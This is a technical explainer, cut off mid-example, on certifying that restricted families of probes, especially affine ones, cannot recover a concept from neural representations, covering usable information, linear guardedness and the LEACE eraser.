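# Certifying that no probe in a restricted family can recover a concept

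## What does it mean to certify that a family of probes cannot recover a concept?

A neural network turns each input into a series of vectors before it produces an output. Each vector is a list of *d* numbers and is called a *representation* of the input, written X below. The numbers have no labels, so researchers who want to know whether X contains some *concept* Z train a second, much smaller model, called a *probe*, to predict Z from X. The concept might be the part of speech of a word or the gender of the person in a biography. If the probe predicts Z well on inputs outside its training data, X contains information about Z.

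Sometimes the aim is to ensure that a concept cannot be recovered. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can train detectors for a collapsed lung. The same vectors can reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, which the hospital does not want to disclose. It can edit the vectors before release with an *eraser*, a function meant to remove the concept, but then it needs evidence that the removal worked. The obvious test is to train a probe on the edited vectors, but if the probe fails, the concept may be gone or the probe may be weak. A certificate guarantees that no probe in a stated *family* V can recover the concept, including those nobody has trained. V could be, for instance, all affine functions of X (weighted sums of the coordinates plus a constant).

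We need a score to compare probes, and most of the theory uses *log loss*. The probe outputs a probability for each possible value of Z, and its loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. Base-two logarithms give the loss in bits. The loss is 1 bit when the probe gives the true value a probability of 1/2, 0.15 bits at 0.9, and 6.6 bits at 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

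The score also needs a baseline, which is the expected loss of the best *constant predictor*, a model that ignores X and always gives the same output. Suppose 90% of the biographies describe men. The best constant predictor always outputs "90% male". Its expected loss is 0.47 bits, and it would be right 90% of the time if it had to name one answer. When constant predictors may output any probabilities, the best one's expected loss equals H(Z), the entropy of the concept. A probe has extracted something from X only if its expected loss is lower than this baseline.

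### Why one failed probe proves little

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found that a new classifier could predict a concept better than chance from vectors on which an adversary had failed. They trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets. At the same time, they trained an adversary, a small network with one hidden layer, to predict the author's race (inferred from dialect and location) from the first network's vectors, and they adjusted those vectors to make the adversary fail. The data were balanced, so chance was 50%. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the vectors and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training.

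The same thing happened with other tasks and attributes. When the main task was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, new classifiers recovered race at 63.1%, gender at 58.5% and age at 57.3%, while the adversaries again scored near 50%. These accuracies are modest, and the training had removed part of the information. But the family of one-hidden-layer networks still contained members that could recover the concept when the adversary could not. This is probably because the adversary had to learn from vectors that kept changing, whereas the later classifier trained on fixed ones.

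Certifying that a family of probes cannot recover a concept requires an upper bound on the score of the best probe in the family. Training a probe gives only a lower bound, because the best probe does at least as well as any trained one. A good score is therefore informative, but a score at chance gives a lower bound of about zero, which we knew before the experiment. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise treats success as good evidence that the information is present, but failure as poor evidence that it is absent. Better training narrows the gap between the trained probe and the best one, but for large neural networks, nothing guarantees that training has found the best member of the family, as Frey and Ethayarajh note in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026).

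### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply the quantity to bound. In their set-up a member *f* of the family takes either a representation *x* or a null input ∅, which stands for having no representation to read, and returns a probability distribution over the values of Z. They write f[x](z) for the probability that *f* assigns to *z* after reading *x*, and define two entropies:

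$$H_V(Z \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Z)\big], \qquad H_V(Z) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Z)\big].$$

The first is the lowest expected log loss in the family when the probe can read X. The second is the lowest when it cannot. (The infimum, inf, is the minimum or, where no member attains a minimum, the limit that members approach.) The *usable information*, or V-information, is the difference:

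$$I_V(X \to Z) = H_V(Z) - H_V(Z \mid X).$$

Xu and colleagues put one condition on the family, which they call optional ignorance because it lets a probe ignore its input. If some member can output a distribution P, the family must also contain a member that outputs P for every input, including the null input ∅. Affine probes and ordinary neural networks meet this condition, because setting the weights on the input to zero makes the output constant. The null input is a convenience, since *Conditional probing* (2021) contains an equivalent definition without it.

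Optional ignorance makes usable information non-negative. If a member of the family outputs the distribution P on ∅, the family also contains a member that outputs P for every *x*, with the same expected loss. Any loss achievable without X is therefore achievable with it, so $H_V(Z \mid X) \le H_V(Z)$.

When the family grows, both entropies fall or stay the same, because an infimum over a larger set cannot be higher, but their difference can rise or fall. For example, let Z be a fair coin and let X equal Z. Take a family with three members: one reads X and gives probability 0.9 to the right answer, and the other two are constants, one always giving 0.9 to heads and the other always giving 0.9 to tails. With X, the best loss is 0.15 bits. Without X, it is 1.74 bits, because both constants are badly overconfident. The usable information is therefore 1.58 bits, even though the concept has only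 one bit of entropy. Adding a constant that gives each outcome probability 0.5 lowers the usable information to 0.85 bits.

The oddity disappears if the family can make any constant prediction, as an affine probe with a free constant term can. Then $H_V(Z)$ equals $H(Z)$ whatever the family's size, and enlarging the family cannot raise the loss with $X$, so usable information never falls when the family grows. We assume this condition from here on.

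At the far end is the family of all functions. For a given *x*, the expected loss of *f* splits into two parts, the entropy of Z given that *x* and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true conditional distribution to f[x]. The divergence is never negative, and it vanishes when f[x] is the true conditional distribution, which an unrestricted family contains. The best loss is then the ordinary conditional entropy H(Z | X), and usable information becomes H(Z) − H(Z | X), Shannon's mutual information I(X; Z). *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) describes mutual information as the theoretical limit on how much anyone can extract. Putting the pieces together, for any trained probe $\hat f$ in V with expected log loss $L(\hat f)$,

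$$H(Z) - L(\hat f) \;\le\; I_V(X \to Z) \;\le\; I(X; Z).$$

A probing experiment estimates the left-hand quantity. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) likewise treats training a probe on log loss as maximising a lower bound on mutual information. A certificate for V gives an upper bound on the middle quantity but not on the right-hand one, so a zero for a restricted family does not show that X and Z are independent.

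What a finding of zero usable information shows depends on the family. A family containing only constants gains nothing from its input, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, so its usable information is zero for every representation and every concept. Richer families can also miss a great deal. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted text. Someone with unlimited computation and the public key can recover the plain text from the encrypted version, so the two have the same mutual information with any label. But for a realistic family of language-processing models, the encrypted version has almost no usable information. Decryption raises usable information, although no processing step can raise mutual information. A certificate for X therefore does not extend to a transformed copy of X, unless the family already contains the transformation followed by a probe.

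This also matters outside cryptography. On three datasets common in fairness research, Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then tested whether other families could recover it. The representations hid the attribute from the family used in training but usually leaked more of it to different ones. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, similarly criticize kernel erasers, which map X into a space of nonlinear features and erase the concept linearly there. Such an eraser protects against linear probes in that feature space, but a probe that is nonlinear in the same features can still recover the concept.

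### Guardedness

A concept is *guarded* when no probe in the family beats the best constant predictor. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) uses an equivalent definition. For a class of loss functions and a probe family V that contains all constants, it defines X as guarding Z if, for every loss in the class, no other random vector would give the best probe in V a higher expected loss. Because V contains the constants, the best probe's loss can never exceed that of the best constant. A vector that is always zero reaches this maximum, since every probe is constant on it. X therefore guards Z exactly when, for every loss in the class, no probe in V does better than the best constant.

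When log loss is the only loss in the class, guardedness is the same as $I_V(X \to Z) = 0$. Belrose and colleagues say that X *linearly guards* Z if it guards Z when V is the set of affine predictors and the class contains every non-negative convex loss, including log loss and squared error. They prove that this holds exactly when the mean of X is the same for every value of Z.

Real representations seldom give an exact zero, and Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, allow for a tolerance. A function *h* applied to the representations ε-guards them with respect to Z if

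$$I_V(h(X) \to Z) < \varepsilon.$$

The expectations here are taken over the *population*, the distribution that generates both past and future examples. Ravfogel and colleagues also define an empirical version, which uses a finite dataset instead. The inequality is the same, but the claim is much weaker because it covers only the examples in that dataset. They left bounds connecting the two versions to future work. Xu and colleagues had already proved a general bound on the gap between sample and population values, which depends on how complex the family is.

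Even when ε is small, a probe may predict the concept with perfect accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a probe that gives probability 1/2 + Δ to the correct label on every example of a balanced binary concept. The probe is always right, but for small Δ its log loss is close to that of a coin flip. With Δ = 0.01, its gain over the constant predictor is only 0.029 bits, which an auditor would report as "less than 0.03 bits".

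But this is the best the family can do only if something stops the probe from becoming more confident. Let X be +1 or −1 and equal to Z, and let the probe's log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds it gives to Z = +1) be *w* times X. If *w* is at most 0.04 in absolute value, the best probe gives the right label a probability of 0.51, and the usable information is the 0.029 bits just mentioned. Without the limit, it is the full bit. The data are the same in both cases, so a bound on usable information means little unless we know the limits on the weights.

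### Four points in the plane

In the standard small example of a concept that one family of probes can recover and another cannot, the representation is equally likely to be any of the four corners of a square. The concept Z is the sign of the product of the representation's two coordinates.

| X | Z |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 |
| (−1, −1) | +1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 |

Ravfogel and colleagues draw nearly the same picture, with a cluster of points in each quadrant. Each value of Z has probability 1/2, so the best constant predictor has a loss of one bit. Z is a function of X, so the mutual information between X and Z is also one bit.

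Now take any affine probe, with log-odds $s(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$. When the truth is +1 its loss is $\ell(s)$, and when the truth is −1 its loss is $\ell(-s)$, where $\ell(t) = \log_2(1 + e^{-t})$ is a convex function. The two corners with Z = +1 are opposite each other, so the weighted sums cancel and *s* averages to *b* over the pair. The same goes for the two corners with Z = −1. For a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value at the average. The expected loss is therefore at least

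$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(-b) \;\ge\; \ell(0) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

No choice of weights brings the loss below one bit, and the constant predictor achieves one bit, so the usable information for affine probes is exactly zero. This is a small certificate that covers infinitely many probes without requiring any of them to be trained.

If the probe can multiply the coordinates, its log-odds can be $\alpha x_1 x_2$. The product equals Z, so the loss is $\ell(\alpha)$ at every corner. This is about 0.01 bits at α = 5 and tends to zero as α grows. The family's usable information is therefore the full bit, the most any family could have. An affine probe could do the same if someone first computed the product and appended it to X as a third coordinate, which is a small version of the encryption example.

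The choice of loss also matters. The linear rule that answers +1 when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and −1 otherwise is right at (1, 1) and at both corners with Z = −1, and wrong only at (−1, −1). It reaches 75% accuracy, against 50% for a constant, even though the representation has zero usable information for affine probes. This is possible because counting errors weights every mistake equally, whereas log loss penalizes a mistake more when the probe is more confident, and an affine probe with this ranking has to be confidently wrong at (−1, −1). The error count is not a convex loss, so linear guardedness gives no guarantee about it.

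The population value and the sample value can differ just as sharply. If we draw four examples at random from the square, the sample misses at least one corner about 91% of the time. Some affine probe then fits every label in the sample, because a line can separate any labelling of three corners. An analyst who computed usable information on such a sample would usually report a large value when the population value is zero.

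The opposite error matters more for erasure. An eraser computed from a *fitting sample* can reduce the usable information in that sample to exactly zero while some remains in the population. As He and colleagues note, a linear probe trained to optimality on the data used to fit the eraser scores exactly at chance by construction, so its score is no evidence about new data. Testing a probe on held-out data is better, but it measures only that probe, so it again gives only a lower bound on the usable information.

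### What a complete certificate contains

Certificates come in two kinds. An exact certificate is a mathematical proof that the usable information is zero under a stated distribution, as for the four points. The distribution can also be the fitting sample itself, in which case the proof covers those examples and no others. A statistical certificate concerns a population that nobody can inspect in full. Someone fixes the eraser, collects a separate *certification sample*, and computes from it a number U such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that sample,

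$$I_V(X \to Z) \le U.$$

The probability is over the random draw of the sample. When the inequality holds, it holds for every probe in the family at once, including one that an attacker chooses after seeing the certificate.

Either way, whoever issues the certificate has to fix the same items:

| Item | Exact certificate for the four points | Statistical certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe family | Affine log-odds in two coordinates | For example, affine log-odds in *d* coordinates |
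| Loss | Log loss | Log loss, in nats or bits |
| Limits on weights | None | For example, norm at most B |
| Population | Uniform on the four corners | The distribution behind the sample and future data |
| Sample | None needed | *n* labelled examples, separate from the fitting sample |
| Confidence level | None needed | 1 − δ |
| Bound | 0 bits | U bits |

Limiting the weights affects each column differently. For affine probes, an exact zero under a limit is also a zero without one, because log loss is convex in the weights, so if no small weights improve on the best constant, no large ones do either. A positive bound that holds under a limit may not hold without it, as the probe with *w* capped at 0.04 showed. Statistical certificates usually need a limit anyway, because without one a single confident mistake can add any number of bits to the loss, and the average loss on a sample is then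 weak evidence about the average in the population.

Research on fair representations has set similar requirements for bounds on a related quantity, the difference between two groups in how often a classifier gives a positive answer. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) requires a bound on the largest such difference over all classifiers. The bound must hold with high probability for the particular sample collected, not only on average over samples or as the sample size goes to infinity. It must also be non-vacuous, which for this difference means below 1. For probes, the equivalent requirement is that U be below H(Z), because the usable information can never exceed H(Z). In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), the user instead chooses the threshold and confidence level first, and the method aims to produce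 a representation that meets them.

Jovanović and colleagues object to restricting the family, because whoever releases a representation cannot control which models other people train on it, and a certificate for, say, kernel models does not cover any other kind. They restrict the representation instead, using a decision tree that assigns each input to one of *k* cells. Downstream users receive only the cell. The researchers estimate from the sample how common each group is in each cell, add a margin for sampling error, and so bound how well any classifier can guess the group. The bounds were tight enough to be useful on several real datasets, but the method reduces a vector of *d* real numbers to one of *k* values. A certificate for a restricted family is more realistic when the vector must stay largely intact, as when someone edits the internal states of a working language model. The theory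 is most complete for the affine family.

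## When do linear probes have exactly nothing to use?

Belrose and colleagues proved that an affine probe has nothing to use exactly when the mean of X is the same for every value of the concept. Checking this takes only *d* averages per class. Several other conditions are equivalent to it.

Suppose the concept has *k* possible values, or classes, each with positive probability, and X has a finite mean. Write Z as a *one-hot* vector, a list of *k* numbers with a 1 in the position of the true class and 0 elsewhere. An affine probe computes one score per class,

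$$\eta(x) = b + Wx,$$

where W is a *k* × *d* matrix of weights and *b* is a list of *k* constants. A loss function L(η, j) turns the scores and the true class *j* into a non-negative number. It is *convex* if the loss at the average of two score vectors is never more than the average of their two losses. Log loss, computed from the probabilities $p_i = e^{\eta_i} / \sum_m e^{\eta_m}$, is convex in the scores.

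The following statements are then equivalent:

- X linearly guards Z.
- Under every non-negative convex loss, no affine probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.
- The class means are equal: E[X | Z = j] = E[X] for every class *j*.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every coordinate of the one-hot Z.
- Every affine function of X has the same average in every class.

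We have seen that the first two statements are equivalent. Equal class means are also equivalent to every affine function of X having the same average in each class. If the class means are equal, so are the averages of any affine function, because E[b + WX | Z = j] = b + W E[X | Z = j]. Conversely, each coordinate of X is an affine function of X, so if every affine function has equal averages, the class means agree in every coordinate. The remaining equivalences take a little more work.

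### Equal means are enough

Take any affine probe and any convex loss, and split the expected loss by class:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[L(\eta(X), Z)] &= \sum_j P(Z=j)\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(\eta(X), j) \mid Z=j\big] \\
&\ge \sum_j P(Z=j)\, L\big(\mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid Z=j],\, j\big) && \text{(Jensen's inequality)} \\
&= \sum_j P(Z=j)\, L\big(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=j],\, j\big) && \text{(linearity)} \\
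&= \sum_j P(Z=j)\, L\big(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X],\, j\big) && \text{(equal means)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Jensen's inequality is the property of convex functions that the four-point example used. The scores in the last line don't depend on the class or on X, so that line is the expected loss of a constant predictor. Therefore, no affine probe can have a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.

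For an affine probe and a convex loss, replacing each representation with the mean of its class never increases the expected loss. If the class means coincide, the replaced representations are all identical, so the probe cannot use them to tell the classes apart.

### Equal means are necessary

For the converse, we only need one convex loss under which some affine probe beats the best constant predictor whenever the means differ. Log loss works. Its best constant predictor gives each class a probability equal to its frequency, with scores $b_i = \log P(Z=i)$ and all weights zero. We then check how the loss changes when the weights move slightly away from zero.

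The derivative of log loss (in nats) with respect to the score $\eta_i$ is $p_i - Z_i$. Row *i* of the weight matrix, $W_i$, multiplies X, so the derivative with respect to that row is $(p_i - Z_i)X$. At the best constant predictor $p_i = P(Z=i)$, and the expected derivative is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(Z=i) - Z_i)\,X\big] = -P(Z=i)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i] - \mathbb{E}[X]\big).$$

If the mean of class *i* differs from the overall mean, this vector is not zero, and a small step in the opposite direction brings the loss below that of the best constant. So if no affine probe improves on the constant, all the class means are equal. (We can swap the derivative and the expectation because $p_i - Z_i$ is at most 1 in absolute value and X has a finite mean.) Belrose and colleagues prove the same result for any loss with bounded partial derivatives, provided the derivative with respect to a wrong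 class's score is never zero and does not depend on which other class is the true one.

Together, the two proofs show that if the usable information for affine probes is zero under log loss, no affine probe can gain anything under any other convex loss either.

Some convex losses cannot replace log loss here. The hinge loss, which support vector machines minimize, is max(0, 1 − ys) for a label *y* of +1 or −1 and a score *s*. Suppose 90% of examples have y = +1, and among these X is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Among the rest, X is +1 with probability 3/4 and −1 otherwise. The class means are 0 and 0.5. At either value of X, more than 85% of examples have y = +1, so a score of 1 minimizes the expected hinge loss. The best affine probe under hinge loss is therefore constant, and an audit that relied on it would miss the difference in means. Under log loss, an affine probe gains about 0.017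 bits over the best constant.

### Zero covariance

Coordinate *j* of the one-hot Z is 1 in class *j* and 0 elsewhere. Hence E[Z_j] = P(Z = j), and E[X_i Z_j] = P(Z = j) E[X_i | Z = j]. Subtracting the product of the means gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big).$$

Since every class has positive probability, the covariance is zero exactly when the two means agree. The covariance is also the negative of the derivative from the previous proof, so the covariances give the direction in which log loss falls fastest when a probe starts from the best constant. The LEACE formula, which the next section derives, sets all the covariances to zero with a single affine map.

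A covariance can be small even when the class means are far apart. For a binary concept with P(Z = 1) = *p*, Cov(X_i, Z) equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the two class means of X_i. If 1% of examples have Z = 1, a difference of one unit gives a covariance of only 0.0099.

The one-hot coding also matters. Suppose three equally likely classes, coded as the numbers 1, 2 and 3, have means 1, −2 and 1. The covariance between X and the code is zero because classes 1 and 3 have the same mean. But class 2 has a different mean, and a probe with a separate score for each class can use that difference.

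### Concepts that take any real value

Some concepts, such as a person's age, have no classes. Belrose and colleagues note that the theory still applies to them if the loss is squared error. The best affine probe is then an ordinary least-squares regression of Z on X. At zero weights and *b* = E[Z], the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights is −2 Cov(Z, X). Squared error is convex, so this constant probe is optimal exactly when the covariance is zero.

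When Z is real-valued, zero covariance still guarantees that no linear probe beats the best constant prediction under squared error, but not under every other convex loss. The proof for those losses uses Jensen's inequality and needs E[X | Z = z] to be the same for every *z*. Zero covariance ensures this for a one-hot Z, but not for a real-valued one. For example, let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability. When X = 0, let Z be 0. When X = 1, let Z be 1 with probability 2/3 and −2 with probability 1/3. Z averages 0 in both cases, so the covariance is zero and a least-squares probe does no better than a constant. Under absolute error, which is convex, the best constant prediction is 0, with an average error of 2/3, but a probe that outputs X has an average error of 1/2.

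### What the theorem covers

When the concept is categorical, the guarantee holds for every affine predictor, with weights of any size, under every non-negative convex loss. This covers multiclass logistic regression, linear support vector machines and least-squares classifiers. The guarantee still holds with a penalty on large weights, because a constant predictor has zero weights and incurs no penalty. It also holds when errors on a rare class are weighted more heavily, because multiplying a convex loss by a positive number that depends only on the true class leaves it convex.

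The guarantee also holds when the class frequencies change, because the theorem depends only on the mean within each class. A representation that guards gender in a balanced collection of biographies also guards it in one where 90% are of men, as long as the distribution of vectors within each gender stays the same. But selecting or weighting examples according to X can break the guarantee, because it can make the class means differ.

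In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) prove a similar theorem for polynomial probes. It also requires higher moments, such as covariances within classes, to match.

### A guarded concept that one threshold can find

A linear rule can still detect a concept when the class means are equal. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let X be a single number that is always 0 when Z = 0. When Z = 1, X is 1 with probability 2/3 and −2 with probability 1/3. The mean of X when Z = 1 is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0, the same as when Z = 0, so X linearly guards Z.

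| Z | X | Share of all examples | The rule "Z = 1 if X is above 0.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | right |
| 1 | −2 | 1/6 | wrong |

The rule is right on 5/6 of examples (83%), while a constant guess is right on 50%. X determines Z completely, since Z = 1 exactly when X is not 0, but a single threshold cannot express that.

The theorem still holds because, as with the four points, the error count is not a convex loss. The error jumps from 1 to 0 as the score crosses the threshold and is flat on either side, so Jensen's inequality can fail. The rule's error rate on the examples with Z = 1 is 1/3, but replacing each of these examples with the class mean, 0, raises it to 1. The same replacement could not have raised a convex loss.

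A logistic probe behaves differently from the rule. Write its log-odds for Z = 1 as s(x) = wx + b, and let ℓ(t) = log₂(1 + e^(−t)), as before. Its expected loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(-b) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\ell(w+b) + \tfrac{1}{6}\,\ell(-2w+b).$$

At *w* = 0, the derivative of the loss with respect to *w* is ℓ′(b)/3 − 2ℓ′(b)/6, which is zero for every *b*. The loss is convex in *w*, so *w* = 0 minimizes it for every *b*. The loss is then ½ℓ(−b) + ½ℓ(b), which is lowest at *b* = 0. The trained probe therefore gives probability 1/2 to both classes on every example, and its loss is 1 bit.

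The probe could have matched the successful rule with s(x) = x − 0.5. Its loss would then be 0.68 bits on each example it gets right and 3.72 bits on each one it gets wrong, or 1.19 bits on average. Shrinking both *w* and *b* by a factor of ten lowers the average only to 1.002 bits. The rare mistakes at X = −2 are so far on the wrong side that they cancel the gain from the many correct answers.

The example also shows that equal averages of affine functions do not guarantee fairness. The score X averages 0 in both classes, but the rule "X above 0.5" selects two thirds of one class and none of the other. Even without a threshold, applying the logistic function to the score makes the averages differ, with 0.50 for Z = 0 and 0.53 for Z = 1.

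A difference in spread can have the same effect without outliers. Suppose X is normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes, but with a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 3 in the other. A threshold near 1.57 classifies 62% of a balanced population correctly.

### Ranking

Researchers often judge a probe by how well it ranks examples, since a ranking does not depend on a threshold. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random example with Z = 1 gets a higher score than a random example with Z = 0, counting ties as one half. A constant score has an AUROC of 0.5.

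In the example above, X itself has an AUROC of 2/3, because there are no ties and an example with Z = 1 outranks one with Z = 0 when its X value is 1, which happens two thirds of the time. As He and colleagues point out, equal class means do not make every linear score uninformative under AUROC. The optimal logistic probe is constant here, so its AUROC of exactly 0.5 is no evidence about other affine scores.

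Training a probe to rank well does not solve this problem. As Gao and Zhou (2012) explain in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, the loss that corresponds to AUROC is discontinuous and non-convex, so practical methods usually minimize a convex function φ of the difference between the scores of a positive and a negative example, such as φ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)). If the class means are equal, this difference averages zero for every affine score. By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of φ is then at least φ(0), which a constant score achieves. This kind of training therefore does not find the linear score with an AUROC of 2/3.

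### Why a good convex loss does not guarantee a good threshold

Log loss is a standard substitute for the error rate because it is classification calibrated: a predictor with the lowest expected log loss among all functions also has the lowest possible error rate. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, observe that this property helps with linear prediction only when the best predictor among all functions is linear. In the example, the best predictor predicts 1 whenever X is not 0, and no affine score with a threshold can do that.

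They also construct a family of cases in which a linear rule makes few errors but the minimizer of a convex loss makes many. In the case where the good rule has a 10% error rate, 45% of examples lie at a small positive number M with label +1, and 45% lie at −M with label −1. Another 5% lie at −1 with label +1, and the last 5% lie at +1 with label −1. The rule "positive when X is above 0" is right 90% of the time, whatever the value of M.

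The class means are 0.9M − 0.1 for label +1 and the negative of that for label −1. At M = 1/9 both are zero, so X linearly guards the label and a logistic probe returns a constant. If M is smaller, the mean of the positive class is below that of the negative class. The logistic probe then gives lower scores to larger values of X, and it is wrong 90% of the time. Ben-David and colleagues show that for every convex loss, however few errors the best linear rule makes, there are distributions on which the minimizer of the loss is almost always wrong.

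### How accurate a threshold can be

Equal means do rule out perfect accuracy. If every score in one class were above a threshold and every score in the other were below it, their averages would differ. *Obstructing Classification via Projection* (Haghighatkhah, Meulemans and colleagues, 2021) states that a plane can strictly separate two finite sets of points only if their convex hulls (the smallest convex regions that contain them) do not meet. The mean of a class lies in its hull, so two classes with the same mean have hulls that meet.

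Accuracy can still come arbitrarily close to 100%. If we change the example so that, when Z = 1, X is 1 with probability 0.99 and −99 with probability 0.01, the means are still equal. But the rule "X above 0.5" is right 99.5% of the time, and X has an AUROC of 0.99.

High accuracy comes at the price of extreme scores, and a simple inequality for the hinge loss shows how extreme. Suppose all scores lie between −B and B, with B at least 1, and call an example *safely correct* if ys ≥ 1. The hinge loss is zero for safely correct examples and at most B + 1 for all others, so its expected value is at most B + 1 times the share of examples that are not safely correct. Ben-David and colleagues use this inequality to limit the errors of a probe that minimizes hinge loss. It also gives a limit under linear guardedness. With balanced classes, the best constant has a hinge loss of 1, and no affine probe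 can do better, so

$$P(\text{not safely correct}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{B+1}.$$

In the original example, the score 2X − 1 is −1 when X = 0, 1 when X = 1, and −5 when X = −2. So B = 5 and the bound is 1/6, exactly the share of examples that the rule gets wrong. An affine probe that gets 99% of a balanced population safely correct must give some examples a score with an absolute value of at least 99. If representations have no such outliers along any direction, equal means limit accuracy more than the extreme cases suggest.

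### A separate guarantee for accuracy

Ravfogel and colleagues therefore propose a second definition of guardedness, based on accuracy. Under it, an eraser ε-guards the concept if the most accurate probe in the family beats the most accurate constant prediction by less than ε.

Neither kind of guardedness implies the other. In the example with X equal to 0, 1 or −2, the concept is linearly guarded, but the best affine rule gains 1/3 in accuracy over the constant. In the earlier hinge-loss example, the same label is more common at both values of X, so no rule is more accurate than the constant. Yet the class means differ, and an affine probe gains under log loss.

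Guardedness in terms of accuracy also limits how differently later classifiers can treat two groups. Ravfogel and colleagues consider any binary linear classifier trained on the erased representations, whatever its task. They measure how much the groups differ in how often they receive each of the classifier's two answers, and add the two absolute differences. If the groups are equally common, the total is at most 4ε. The factor of 4 cannot be reduced, because the rule "X above 0.5" reaches it. That rule answers "yes" for 2/3 of one group and none of the other, so the total is 4/3, four times its gain in accuracy.

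Certifying accuracy in this way is harder than comparing class means because it requires maximizing a non-convex quantity over all affine rules. Ben-David and colleagues note that finding the best such rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. This offers little protection against an attacker, who needs only a good rule and may find one using a single coordinate. Sorting the examples by that coordinate and trying each threshold finds the best rule for it.

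## How does closed-form erasure reach exact zero?

Class means are rarely equal to begin with, so erasing the concept requires editing the representation to make them equal. For affine probes, a formula that Belrose and colleagues derived in 2023 and named LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this exactly. It needs only averages and covariances, and no probe has to be trained.

An affine eraser has the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a *d* × *d* matrix and *b* is a vector. Let Σ_XZ be the cross-covariance matrix, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is Cov(X_i, Z_j). Adding *b* does not change any covariance, so

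$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(X), Z) = P\,\Sigma_{XZ}.$$

By the theorem on zero covariance, r(X) linearly guards Z exactly when P times the cross-covariance matrix of X and Z is zero. Each column of that matrix is a multiple of a class mean's offset from the overall mean, so P must send every offset to zero, which moves all the class means to the same point.

With *k* classes, the columns of Σ_XZ sum to zero, so they span at most *k* − 1 directions. For a binary concept, the only direction is δ, the difference between the two class means. Representations often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the eraser can leave most of them unchanged. But it has to remove as many dimensions for a weak correlation as for a strong one. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the concept is a vector with as many coordinates as X and the cross-covariance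 matrix is invertible. Even though the covariances are small, only P = 0 meets the condition, so the erased representation is the same for every input.

### The smallest edit

P = 0 would also erase gender, along with everything else, so the condition alone does not pick out a useful eraser. Belrose and colleagues choose the eraser with the smallest mean squared edit, E‖r(X) − X‖². Write μ for the mean of X and Σ for its covariance matrix, and suppose that Σ is invertible (otherwise pseudoinverses replace the inverses below). For any P, the best constant is b = μ − Pμ, which leaves the overall mean where it was. The eraser then works in five steps:

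1. Centre the vector by subtracting μ.
2. Whiten it by multiplying by W = Σ^(−1/2), which gives every direction a variance of 1.
3. Project it orthogonally onto the span of the columns of WΣ_XZ, the directions in which the whitened vector covaries with the concept. Call this projection Π.
4. Unwhiten the result by multiplying by W⁻¹.
5. Subtract the result from the original vector.

In one line,

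$$r(x) = x - W^{-1}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mu).$$

*Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* has a short proof that this edit is the smallest. With the best constant, the mean squared edit equals the sum of the squared entries of (P − I)Σ^(1/2). Substituting D = PΣ^(1/2) turns the problem into finding the matrix D closest to Σ^(1/2) that satisfies DWΣ_XZ = 0, which means that every row of D must be perpendicular to the columns of WΣ_XZ. The closest such matrix is found by subtracting from each row of Σ^(1/2) its projection onto the span of those columns, which gives D = Σ^(1/2)(I − Π). Multiplying on the right by W gives P = I − W⁻¹ΠW, which is the matrix in the formula.

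For a binary concept the formula becomes

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta .$$

The numerator is proportional to the centred score of a least-squares probe for the concept. The eraser therefore computes the best linear prediction of Z and moves the vector along δ in proportion to that prediction. *Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations* (2026) whitens with the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance, which gives the same eraser because the two matrices differ only by a multiple of δδᵀ.

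In practice, the means and covariances come from a fitting sample, so the zero is exact only for that sample.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose X has two coordinates, two equally likely classes, and

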